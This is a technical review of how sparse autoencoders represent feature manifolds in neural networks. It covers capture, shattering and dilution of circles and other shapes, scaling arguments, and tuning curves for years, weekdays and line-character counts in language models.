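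An earlier model, described in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007), learns about position first and makes the units local in a separate step. The network first learns to extract features that change slowly as a simulated animal moves, which gives a distributed code with position and direction spread over many units. A final sparse-coding step turns this code into localised fields. That step cannot add information about position, so it changes only the form of the code. The same model produces units that respond to places, head directions or views, depending on how the animal moves.

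The number of fields per unit also depends on the inputs and the size of the network. *Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs* (2021) applies non-negative sparse coding to simulated grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions. With a wide variety of grid cells, the units learned single place fields that covered the environment. With less variety, or with fewer units in the code, some units responded at several separate places, so they weren't local in the room even though the code was sparse.

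Findings differ on how reliably place fields emerge. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024) obtained them by limiting the total activity of a recurrent autoencoder trained on continuous experience. Continuity isn't always necessary, since Amil and colleagues obtained place fields from shuffled images. Lane, Simos and Priestley (2024) reported that in simple simulations of navigation, models that constrain activity or predict future observations often fail to learn place fields.

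## When a sparse autoencoder spans a manifold and when it tiles it

In the experiments on simulated rooms and steady tones, every input came from a single manifold. A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model has a harder task, because its inputs are sums of points from several manifolds. A few of its units can together span a whole manifold, or many units can each cover a small part of it.

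### The additive mixture of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation vector as

x = Σ mᵢ, summed over the manifolds i in S

where mᵢ is a point on manifold i and S is the set of manifolds present in that input, a small fraction of the total. Each manifold lies in a flat space whose dimension is its embedding dimension kᵢ. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition occurs when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the dimension of the activation space. Bhalla and colleagues use this as a working model and do not claim that real networks follow it exactly.

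To describe x, a code has to specify which manifolds are present and where the point lies on each. Fel and colleagues argue that sparsity is the right assumption only for the first task. Few manifolds are present at once, but a point on any one may need several coordinates. An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't make this distinction, because it counts or penalizes every active unit in the same way.

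### Capture, shattering and dilution on a circle

Bhalla and colleagues say an autoencoder captures a manifold at precision ε if one fixed group of atoms, with the activities the encoder assigns, reconstructs every point on the manifold to within ε. The group may contain no more atoms than the manifold's embedding dimension, which is two for a circle. If activities can be negative, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) capture a circle of radius one exactly, with activities cos θ and sin θ at angle θ.

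Most sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative activities, so two atoms can reconstruct only points in the wedge between them. Wherever the two atoms point, some point on the circle is at least 90° away from both. The best reconstruction of that point is zero, so the error equals the radius. So no non-negative code can capture a circle centred on the origin under the strict definition.

A constant vector in the decoder could shift the circle into the wedge. But the decoder adds this vector for every input, so both units would have to stay active to cancel it even when the circle's concept was absent.

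Three atoms 120° apart are enough to span the circle with non-negative activities, just as three distant landmarks were enough on the simplex. Each unit again has a broad tuning curve, ⅔(1 + cos(θ − φ)), where φ is the angle of its atom. This is as close to capture as a non-negative code can get.

In the other two regimes, the number of atoms is much larger than the embedding dimension. In shattering, different points activate sets of units that hardly overlap, as when eight units each respond to a separate 45° arc. In dilution, several units with heavily overlapping fields respond to each point. With 24 units that each cover 90° of the circle, for example, six are active at any point, and no small group accounts for the whole circle.

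*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this research took place, places dilution between shattering and capture. That order reflects how much different points share units. The benchmark below shows that the regimes appear in a different order as k increases.

### Why a sparse code favours narrow fields

An l1 penalty is proportional to total activity, and on a circle it falls as the fields become narrower. All the codes in this table exactly reconstruct a circle of radius one, using non-negative activities and evenly spaced atoms.

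| Atoms | Active at a typical point | Width of each field | Average total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 360° | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 240° | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2 | 180° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 2 | 90° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 2 | 30° | 1.01 |

The code closest to capture has the highest total activity. Using atoms that point in nearly the same direction as the input lowers the total, because less of their activity cancels out. The total can never fall below 1, so the first few extra atoms give most of the possible reduction.

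A limit on the number of active units also favours tiling. If the code can use only one active unit for the circle, eight evenly spaced atoms explain 95% of the variance, and 24 explain more than 99%. Two signed atoms explain all of it, but they use two active units at almost every point. Fel and colleagues make the same argument for curved manifolds in general. When few units can be active, the best ordinary sparse code approximates each region by a single direction instead of using a full set of coordinates. They regard tiling as the predictable result of applying the wrong kind of sparsity to a manifold.

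Tiling reduces the total activity by less if the circle isn't centred at the origin. Suppose every point on the circle has the same additional component, perpendicular to the circle's plane and three times as long as its radius. Three atoms can then reconstruct the circle with a total activity of about 3.61, and no number of atoms can reduce this below 3.16. Tiling therefore reduces the total activity by at most 12%, compared with 50% for the centred circle. How strongly an l1 penalty favours local fields depends on a manifold's position as well as its shape.

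### The subspace recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a group of atoms can capture a manifold under certain conditions. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat space of dimension k, and k of the dictionary's atoms span exactly that space. Let μ be the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute dot product between any two of its unit-length atoms. If μ is less than 1/(2k − 1) and the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most η, an idealised sparse decoder using only those k atoms reconstructs every point to within a constant multiple of η. The constant grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2k − 1).

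The idealised decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a code one atom at a time. It picks the atom with the largest absolute dot product with the input and subtracts the input's projection onto that atom. It then picks an atom for the remainder in the same way and refits the activities of all the atoms chosen so far. Low coherence ensures that no atom outside the group resembles the manifold's points more closely than the atoms in the group do.

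For a circle, k = 2 and the coherence must be below 1/3, so any two atoms must be between about 70° and 110° apart. A plane has room for only two such atoms. None of the non-negative codes in the table meets this condition. Three atoms 120° apart have dot products of −0.5, and four atoms along the axes include opposite pairs with dot products of −1. The theorem covers signed activities, so it doesn't apply to a ReLU network that has to represent a centred circle.

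Low reconstruction error alone cannot guarantee capture either. When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, the same vector has many exact codes, and most of them use atoms outside the group. One version of the paper's theorem applies to the autoencoder itself, and its proof bounds the activity outside the group by the reconstruction error. That bound fails for codes that use outside atoms, so the proof works only if the encoder also finds a sufficiently sparse code, which is why the idealised decoder matters.

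The guarantee also covers only one manifold at a time. An input that sums points from four circles needs eight signed atoms, and the same kind of condition then requires a coherence below 1/15, or 0.067. But any 512 atoms in 128 dimensions, the size of the benchmark below, have a coherence of at least 0.077. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee recovery at this size, though recovery may still succeed because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

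### From the idealised decoder to a trained encoder

A trained encoder computes its code in one pass and cannot revise its choice of atoms. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of a single linear layer followed by a fixed non-linear function cannot recover every sparse code when the input has fewer dimensions than the code has entries. This is a worst-case result. Earlier theorems show that an encoder whose weights start close to the true atoms can find the right active units for most inputs, and methods that take several steps can get closer to the best code.

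This shortfall is usually called the amortisation gap, because the encoder learns one general rule instead of solving a new problem for each input. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an autoencoder's failure comes from this gap. In their synthetic data, the test inputs combined factors that had never occurred together in training. For example, the training inputs might pair factors 1 and 2, and factors 2 and 3, while the test inputs paired factors 1 and 3.

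Sparse autoencoders recovered the factors poorly on the new combinations. Recovery still fell short when the researchers kept the learned atoms but replaced the encoder with FISTA, an iterative method that solves for a sparse code separately on each input. With the true atoms, FISTA recovered the factors almost perfectly at every scale they tested. Many of the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, so most of the failure came from the dictionary rather than the encoder.

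These factors were single directions rather than curved manifolds, but the result still matters for the theorem, which assumes that the dictionary contains atoms spanning the right space. Training may fail to find those atoms. A classical dictionary-learning method did better on small problems but also failed when there were many factors. On activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on all eight datasets when they used codes solved separately for each input, with a learned dictionary, instead of TopK codes.

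### A benchmark with 48 known manifolds

To test their account, Bhalla and colleagues created data from manifolds they had chosen. They used six variants of each of eight types: line segments, circles, flat discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets). The researchers centred every manifold and scaled it to the same average size so that the largest would not dominate the training loss. They then placed each one in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space.

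Every input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The researchers trained nine TopK autoencoders on two million of these inputs. Each network had 512 units, and k ranged from 3 to 25.

The embedding dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to 126, counting one dimension for each segment. By the paper's criterion, the benchmark therefore falls just short of superposition, although randomly oriented subspaces still overlap. It should be an easier test than a language model with far more concepts than dimensions.

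Support size measures how many units the network uses for a manifold. It counts the units that pass the cut-offs used for receptive field spread, including activity on at least 10% of the test inputs that contain the manifold. Any other given manifold is present in only 3 of 47 such cases (6.4%), so the 10% cut-off excludes units that respond only to that other manifold. It also excludes the most local units, which makes severe shattering harder to detect.

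Restricted R² measures how well a few atoms reconstruct one manifold's contribution to the sum. The calculation starts with all the test inputs that contain the manifold:

1. Choose the atom whose direction explains most of the variance in the manifold's true contributions.
2. Remove that direction from the contributions, choose the best atom for what remains, and repeat until there are n atoms.
3. Keep the activities of these n units, set all the others to zero and run the decoder.
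4. Divide the squared error by the variance of the true contributions and subtract the result from 1.

A restricted R² near 1 indicates capture when n, the number of units kept, equals the manifold's embedding dimension. Shattering gives a low score. For example, if eight units each respond to one arc of a circle, which has embedding dimension two, keeping two of them gives a restricted R² of only about 0.24.

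The score also penalises non-negative codes that span a manifold well. The four-atom code in the table needs a pair of opposite atoms for each axis. Restricted to two atoms, it covers only the positive half of each axis and scores 0.5. Allowing two more atoms may not help, because the first two directions already explain all the variance in the plane and their opposites would add none.

### Why capture peaks near k = 4

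Restricted R² was highest near k = 4 and fell on either side. At the lowest k, unrelated manifolds shared units, and each manifold was split among those units. At intermediate k, Bhalla and colleagues report compact groups of units that span each manifold's subspace. At high k, the code was diluted, with many redundant units responding to each point and individual units becoming less specific.

The paper attributes this progression to "increasing sparsity", by which it means a larger k. A larger k allows more active units, so the codes become less sparse in the usual sense. In the benchmark, dilution appears when the sparsity limit is loose, not when it is tight.

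Each input contains four manifolds, which could explain the peak. Four is the smallest k at which each manifold can have its own active unit. When k is larger, the network can divide each manifold's contribution among several units, so the few units used to compute restricted R² account for a smaller share of it.

Bhalla and colleagues link successful capture of a manifold to a match between sparsity and the manifold's embedding dimension, which ranges from one to four in this benchmark. But k limits the number of active units across the whole input. An average input contains four manifolds with a combined embedding dimension of 10.5, so spanning them all would take about ten or eleven signed atoms. At k = 4, each manifold has only one active unit on average, which is too few to encode both coordinates of a point on a circle.

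The code at the peak is therefore probably the least fragmented of the nine, not one that fully captures the manifolds. Only one network had a k below 4, so there is little evidence of a decline on that side. When the researchers grouped units by how they activated together, the groups matched the true manifolds most clearly at k between about 8 and 16, a range that includes 10.5. Repeating the benchmark with two or eight manifolds per input would show whether the peak shifts with the number of manifolds.

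Capture can fail even when activities are allowed to be negative. In the benchmark of Fel and colleagues, the ordinary TopK network allowed negative activities, but its average restricted R² was only about 0.53 at its best setting, far below the scores of the block-sparse codes. Half of the factors were line segments, each of which a single signed atom can capture, so the curved manifolds may well have scored below this average.

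### How extra units can crowd out rare features

A larger dictionary gives the network more atoms to spend, and it may spend them on tiling manifolds that it already represents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing units between features. They assume that each unit serves one feature and that different features occupy subspaces at right angles. The expected loss is then

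Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of units assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the lowest loss those units can achieve when it is present. The loss includes both reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty.

A feature that is either present at a fixed strength or absent needs only one unit. That unit reduces the feature's loss from 1 to λ, the penalty on activity, and a second unit would not reduce it further. If all features are like this, a network with N units learns the N most common ones, and each added unit represents a new feature.

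A sparse autoencoder can keep using additional units to represent the same manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an l1 penalty on a circle and showed the results for 4, 8 and 24 units. With more units, each one responded to a narrower arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss did not level off until the autoencoder had dozens of units.

The falling total activity in the earlier table accounts for this gain. But the trained networks can only approximate those codes. With eight or more atoms, the exact tuning curves have a sharp corner at the peak, while a ReLU unit's tuning curve on a circle is a truncated cosine, which is rounded there.

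A circle can take up units that could have represented a rare feature. Suppose that the circle is present in one input in 100, the rare feature in one input in 100,000, and λ = 0.1. With the exact codes, a ninth unit for the circle lowers the average loss by about 0.000012, while a first unit for the rare feature lowers it by 0.9/100,000, or 0.000009. The network should therefore use the ninth unit to tile the circle more finely and leave the rare feature undiscovered. A tenth unit would lower the loss more if it represented the rare feature, because the gain from tiling a circle shrinks quickly.

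The number of features a whole network learns depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature is proportional to n^−β, where n is the number of units representing it. If β is small, extra units keep reducing the loss, but slowly. If β is greater than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N, the total number of units. If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a network with ten times as many units learns only about five times as many features.

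A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation, the most common feature was a manifold, every other feature needed just one unit, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a network with 100 million units learned about 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining units went to the manifold.

### Does this happen in practice?

Whether a sparse autoencoder spans a manifold or tiles it depends partly on the manifold's shape. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 units. When the points' distance from the origin also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two units per dimension. The networks probably used one unit for each direction along each axis, as in the four-atom code for the circle. JumpReLU networks gave the same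 result.

Michaud and colleagues consider variation in distance more realistic because features can be present with different strengths, and they call this result probably the strongest argument against the problem. One likely cause is the encoder's fixed offsets. If a ReLU unit with a unit-length weight vector has an offset that gives it a 90° field on a circle of radius 1, its field would be 139° wide at radius 2, and it would never respond at radius 0.5. A unit with no offset has a field of the same width at every radius, but that width is always 180°.

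The l1 penalty itself still favours narrow fields at every radius, because doubling the input doubles all the activities in the best exact code. A TopK encoder without a separate offset for each unit selects units by the input's direction alone, so it could tile such a manifold at any radius. The plateau may therefore not apply to TopK networks.

Estimates of α from real networks are uncertain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the units in two of Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, which cover the Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes, the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each unit matches one feature. But the slope in their model is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. With frequencies declining that slowly, an autoencoder would favour learning new features over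 tiling old ones. But tiling would distort the measurement, because it represents one common feature with many units that each fire less often. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

The researchers also looked for tiling in the atoms, because units that finely tile a low-dimensional manifold should have neighbours pointing in almost the same direction. In Gemma Scope autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions, but few were nearly identical. Some of the autoencoders had between 10 and 100 units with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they examined closely, each of these neighbours was dead, meaning that it did not fire once in over 250 million tokens (fragments of text). Many of the live units responded to single digits or letters,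 so they may be left over from incomplete tiling earlier in training.

By contrast, a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 units in the autoencoder for Inception-v1, an older image classifier, had a very similar neighbour. Some of these units may be duplicates, which an l1 penalty does little to discourage.

This test can detect only very fine tiling. Atoms for 24 evenly spaced arcs of a circle are 15° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.966, just below the 0.97 threshold. For eight arcs, the similarity is 0.71. A network could therefore divide many manifolds into coarse arcs without producing any nearly identical atoms. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders lose rare features in this way. Tuning curves on known manifolds are a more direct test of tiling. Bhalla and colleagues used them in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the autoencoders were in the dilution regime.

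## What sparse autoencoder units respond to in language models

To draw a tuning curve, researchers need a variable they can set, such as the year mentioned in a sentence. Bhalla and colleagues tested how sparse autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B respond to nine such variables. Researchers at Anthropic had already done this in another model for the number of characters since the last line break, which the text never mentions.

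### Autoencoders and test sentences

Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoders on activations from layer 19 of Llama's 32 layers, using 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text. They compared five architectures: ReLU with an l1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the total number of active units across a batch of inputs, so one input can have more active units than another. A Matryoshka autoencoder has nested groups of units, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own. The main experiments used only the 16 of 25 autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

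Six of the variables came from sentence templates:

| Variable | Sentences | Template | Shape in activation space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 150 | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | Line |
| Age | 99 | "They are … years old." | Line |
| Day | 420 | "It's (time) on (day)" | Circle |
| Year | 199 | "The date is …" | Helix |
| Colour | about 900 | "The hex code … is for the color" | Paraboloid |
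| Location | about 4,000 | "The geographical coordinates … are in the country of" | Branching tree |

The other three were formality, sentence length and political slant. In every case, the researchers recorded only the activation vector at the last token.

### Units for decades and last digits

The researchers plotted each autoencoder's top ten units for the years. Many respond to one limited range of years, with activity that rises and falls smoothly, and neighbouring fields overlap. Most of the autoencoders also have the last-digit units mentioned earlier, which respond every ten years and so are selective but not local.

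Together, 20 decade units and ten digit units can identify any of 199 consecutive years, while a code with a separate unit for each year would need 199 units.

The last-digit units may partly reflect how Llama splits text into tokens. Its tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 1987 becomes "198" and "7". The vector recorded for 1987 is therefore the one at the token "7". A unit that detects this token in any context would have the same tuning curve as a unit for years ending in 7. Testing the units on prices or page numbers would help distinguish the two kinds of unit. The decade units are harder to explain this way, because the model has to carry the decade forward from the previous token.

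*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence that Llama-3.1-8B represents numbers in base ten. For questions such as which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of adding directly on a cycle of twelve. The features that compute the sum repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Units whose activation recurs every ten years would fit this representation, although the experiment concerned sums, not dates.

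The tuning curves are less tidy for hue and sentence length, where Bhalla and colleagues describe the units' selectivity as mixed. When they reconstructed a manifold from a growing number of units, each unit approximated one region, and the regions gradually covered the whole shape.

### Weekday fields and uncertain days

In the weekday maps described earlier, the boundaries between fields followed angles for TopK and straight lines for networks with an l1 penalty. This difference could matter when a sentence leaves the day uncertain. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the balance between the two days became more even, the vectors stayed close to the direction of one day and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than along the arc to the other day. For an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to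 the centre than for a definite day.

If the seven days are evenly spaced and a ReLU unit's field ends halfway to each neighbouring day, the field's straight boundary in the plane of the circle lies 90% of the way from the centre to the circle. A vector that starts on the circle within the field and moves 21% of the way to the centre crosses this boundary, silencing the unit. A wedge-shaped TopK field with its tip at the centre would still contain the vector. The two units could therefore have similar tuning curves for definite days but behave differently when the day is uncertain. This prediction follows from the geometry, and the maps don't test it.

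### Why the study describes the codes as diluted

Bhalla and colleagues tested for capture with restricted R², the measure from their synthetic benchmark, and averaged the results over manifolds and architectures. The variance explained rose as they allowed more units, and levelled off only when the number of units was well above the manifolds' embedding dimensions. So on average, no small group of units accounts for a whole manifold.

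This result counts against capture but not against shattering, since a code made of eight separate arcs also needs all eight units. The case for dilution rests on the overlap between tuning curves and on which units tend to be active together. To measure the latter, the researchers set sₐ to 1 when unit a is active and to −1 when it is not. They then fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets:

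p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jₐᵦsₐsᵦ + Σ hₐsₐ)

The first sum runs over pairs of units and the second over single units. The terms hₐ account for how often each unit is active. The coupling Jₐᵦ is positive if, given the state of all the other units, one unit being active makes the other more likely to be active, and negative if it makes the other less likely to be active.

Averaging the signs of the couplings over all pairs in a group gives a score between −1 and 1. Capture should give a score near 1 and shattering a score near −1. Dilution should give a score in between, because units with overlapping fields are active together while units with distant fields are not. If couplings were positive between overlapping fields and negative otherwise, eight separate arcs of a circle would score −1, and 24 units that each cover 90° would score −0.13. Bhalla and colleagues report mixed signs within groups in the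 Llama autoencoders, which fits dilution.

The plateau may exaggerate how many units a manifold needs, because the test sentences vary in more than one way. The 60 sentences for each weekday have different clock times. In very similar sentences, Gupta and colleagues found that clock time accounted for the direction of greatest variance, while the weekday circle lay in the next two directions. Even if two or three units span the weekday circle perfectly, explaining all the variance takes more units for clock time, unless the researchers first average over the times.

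The sparsity settings may also have contributed. The TopK networks kept between 64 and 256 units active on every token, and a large k led to dilution in the synthetic benchmark. Nobody knows how many concepts an average token carries in Llama, so it is unclear whether these values of k are too large.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In text with a fixed line width, a line breaks when the next word would not fit. To predict the break, a language model needs to track how many characters the line already contains, even though its input tokens come without character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability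 at every width.

The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one sparse code for several layers. Among its 10 million units, they found ten with smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the character count. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most character counts, two units are active, and as the count increases, one weakens while the next strengthens. The receptive fields are wider at higher counts.

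The average activation vectors for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. This curvature makes the local fields possible. The crosscoder's units have half-space fields, like those of ReLU autoencoders, so if the counts lay on a straight line, no unit could respond only to a middle range of them. Reconstructions from the ten units alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms.

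A linear readout also recovers the count from these activations, with an R² of 0.985, although the counts lie along a curve rather than in a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues think the model uses a curve because neighbouring counts have to be distinguishable. On a straight line, keeping 150 counts distinguishable would require some vectors to be much longer than others. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart with vectors of similar length. The representation is still imprecise, since classifiers trained to read out the exact count had a root mean squared error of 5 characters.

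Ten units are too many to capture a six-dimensional curve under Bhalla and colleagues' definition, but the code looks less diluted than those in Llama. If each unit's field overlaps only with those of its immediate neighbours, 9 of the 45 pairs overlap and 36 do not. The simplified rule used for the circle then gives a score of −0.6, which is closer to shattering. However, the researchers selected these ten units for their smooth, strong tuning, and other units may add redundancy.

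The causal tests changed the subspace that contains the curve, not individual units. In one test, deleting this subspace from the activations of a single early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The control was deleting a random subspace of the same size.

The other test used a text with lines of up to 50 characters. The last line had 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break. The researchers then replaced the average vector for the true count with the one for a different count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This changed whether the model predicted a break, and replacing only the six-dimensional part had this effect too. The model therefore uses the curve to decide where lines end. The evidence for the individual units is less direct,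 since it depends on how well they reconstruct the curve.

Crosscoders of different sizes learned very similar fields for the character count, whereas in the circle experiments of Michaud and colleagues, the fields kept getting narrower as units were added. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the fields. That could explain why the fields fall in the same positions, but not why they don't get narrower in a larger crosscoder.

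Some units did split, but according to a second variable. Three units respond when the character count is between about 20 and 45. One does so at every line width, another mainly when lines are long, and the third mainly near the end of the line. A tuning curve for the character count alone would not show these differences.

### The same counter in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of this work with public models and autoencoders. It uses 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters per line and ranks units by how much their average activity varies with position in the line. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, many of the top units have hill-shaped tuning curves. One Llama unit peaks at about 62 characters and one Gemma unit at about 69. The peaks of the top 20 units cover almost the whole line in both models.

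GPT-2's units have less clean tuning curves, with more activity near the ends of the line. The GPT-2 models also predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 78% for Gemma-2-9B. Clear local fields occurred in the models that could do the task, which suggests that the fields depend on what the model has learned and not only on the sparse code, although the autoencoders for the different models came from different projects.

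Because every line had the same maximum width, the number of characters so far and the number remaining always added up to about 150. A unit that peaks at 62 characters could equally represent 88 remaining. Gurnee and colleagues used many widths and found separate units for the current count, the line width and the distance to the line's end.

In both studies, the usual ways of interpreting units did not reveal these roles. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions often sounded plausible but left out the units' connection with position. Gurnee and colleagues had seen dozens of units that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not tell how they differed from reading the activating examples. The differences became clear only when the researchers varied the position systematically.

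### Local tuning without a sparse autoencoder

Language models have some local tuning before anyone trains a sparse code on them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined the neurons of 17 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Every model had hundreds to thousands of well-tuned neurons whose activity peaked at a middle range of numbers. Among each model's 30 best-tuned neurons, these were common in Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent in Qwen models.

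Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number, a common way to search for number neurons, returned only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily. The researchers found the bell-shaped ones by ranking neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted their activity on held-out numbers. Linear correlation can also miss sparse autoencoder units, because a unit that peaks at the middle of a range can have zero correlation with the variable.

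Claude 3.5 Haiku also has attention heads with local tuning. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that respond to the approaching end of a line, each most strongly at a different distance from it. One head's output was similar with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the heads' combined output distinguished all the distances. The researchers imposed no sparsity constraint on these heads.

Fields also widen without a sparse code. The classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read out exact counts responded over wider ranges at higher counts, as the crosscoder units did. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) points to a possible cause. In language models, the logarithms of numbers explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances between their representations, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. The ranges 10 to 20, 20 to 40 and 40 to 80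 are equally long on a logarithmic scale. Units with equally wide fields in activation space would therefore have wider fields at higher numbers when plotted against the number itself.

### Larger dictionaries and images

Evidence from text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, also suggests that units do not always become narrower in larger dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on two such models. About 70% of the units in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 units had a match in every larger one. The researchers also tested hierarchies of concepts, such as places within larger places. In some cases a unit for a broad concept disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned at a still larger size alongside units for the narrower concepts.

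Their theory assumes that each feature is a direction, and a match between two units does not show how either covers a continuous variable. So the result limits how general the splitting problem can be, but it doesn't rule out finer tiling on particular manifolds.

Fragmented units are common in vision models too. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, standard autoencoders trained on DINOv2 often split one object or surface among several units, so the map of a unit's activity has holes inside the region it should cover. The paper attributes this partly to the training loss, which treats every image patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not encourage neighbouring patches to activate the same units.

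The proposed remedy divides each patch's code into a part meant to be similar across neighbouring patches and a part for local detail. On synthetic images with known concepts, this improved concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, the units matched concepts better and covered more coherent regions, but reconstruction of fine detail worsened. A unit can fail to activate on parts of a staircase without responding more strongly to one kind of staircase, so fragmentation across an image is different from tiling a manifold.

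### From templates to ordinary text

Most of the Llama tuning curves come from one template per variable, but ordinary text is much more varied. Gupta and colleagues collected web page excerpts ending in the name of a day and projected the vectors for those names onto the plane of the weekday circle. Vectors for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. Subtracting that shift reduced the scatter to 0.23.

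A change of context can therefore move a vector in this plane by nearly as much as a change of day. A unit that responds only to Tuesday in one template may also respond to Monday in another, or to neither. The unit may avoid this if it uses other parts of the 4,096-number vector to correct for context. A tuning curve from a single template can't show whether the unit does this, so researchers need to repeat the measurement with different sentences.

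Another limitation is the use of only the last token, which is "outside" in the temperature template and the full stop in the age template. The tuning curves for these variables therefore show what information is still present after the number. A unit that responds at the number itself and then becomes inactive would not appear in them.

The choice of variables also limits what such studies can find, because a unit will seem to have no clear tuning if it responds to something nobody thought to vary. Bhalla and colleagues addressed this by using the Ising couplings to group the units of a BatchTopK autoencoder without labels. They recovered groups for temperature, colour and political slant, as well as one they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

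In a small comparison, with three units for each of three known manifolds, the couplings clearly separated the units by manifold, but the similarity between atoms did not. A search that looks only for atoms pointing in similar directions may therefore miss many manifolds. However, Bhalla and colleagues consider the coupling method unreliable when units have mixed selectivity, as many in these autoencoders do.

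## What a localised receptive field supports as an explanation

Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama has a unit whose tuning curve peaks at Tuesday and is zero on every other day. A researcher could make four claims about this unit, each stronger than the last.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The unit is selective for Tuesday | A tuning curve that holds up on held-out sentences |
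| The unit stands for the concept of Tuesday | High precision and recall on varied text, for weak as well as strong activity |
| The concept is in the model, not made by the method | No such unit when the same method runs on an untrained model or a random dictionary, and a matching unit in new training runs |
| The model uses it | A change to the unit that alters predictions about the day and little else, compared with an equally large change in a random direction |

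A tuning curve describes how the latent code responds to inputs, so even a perfect one supports only claims about selectivity and meaning. Claims about the model need other experiments, because the curve also depends on the autoencoder.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

A simple check for artefacts is to apply the method to an untrained network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) cites earlier work that trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that automatic explanations of the resulting units could still look plausible. This is probably because the text already has structure before the network processes it. Each token enters the network as its own vector, and random layers roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so an autoencoder can find a unit for the token "Tuesday" even if the network has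 learned nothing about days.

This control casts more doubt on some of the Llama results than on others. If the units for the last digit of a year only detect tokens such as "7", they could also appear in an untrained network. The order of the weekdays could not arise that way, because random vectors for the seven names would all be about equally far apart, and a unit that covers Tuesday and Wednesday would be no more likely than one that covers Tuesday and Saturday. Fields that span neighbouring values are therefore better evidence of learning than fields confined to a single token. Plotting the same tuning curves for a copy of Llama with random weights would test this directly.

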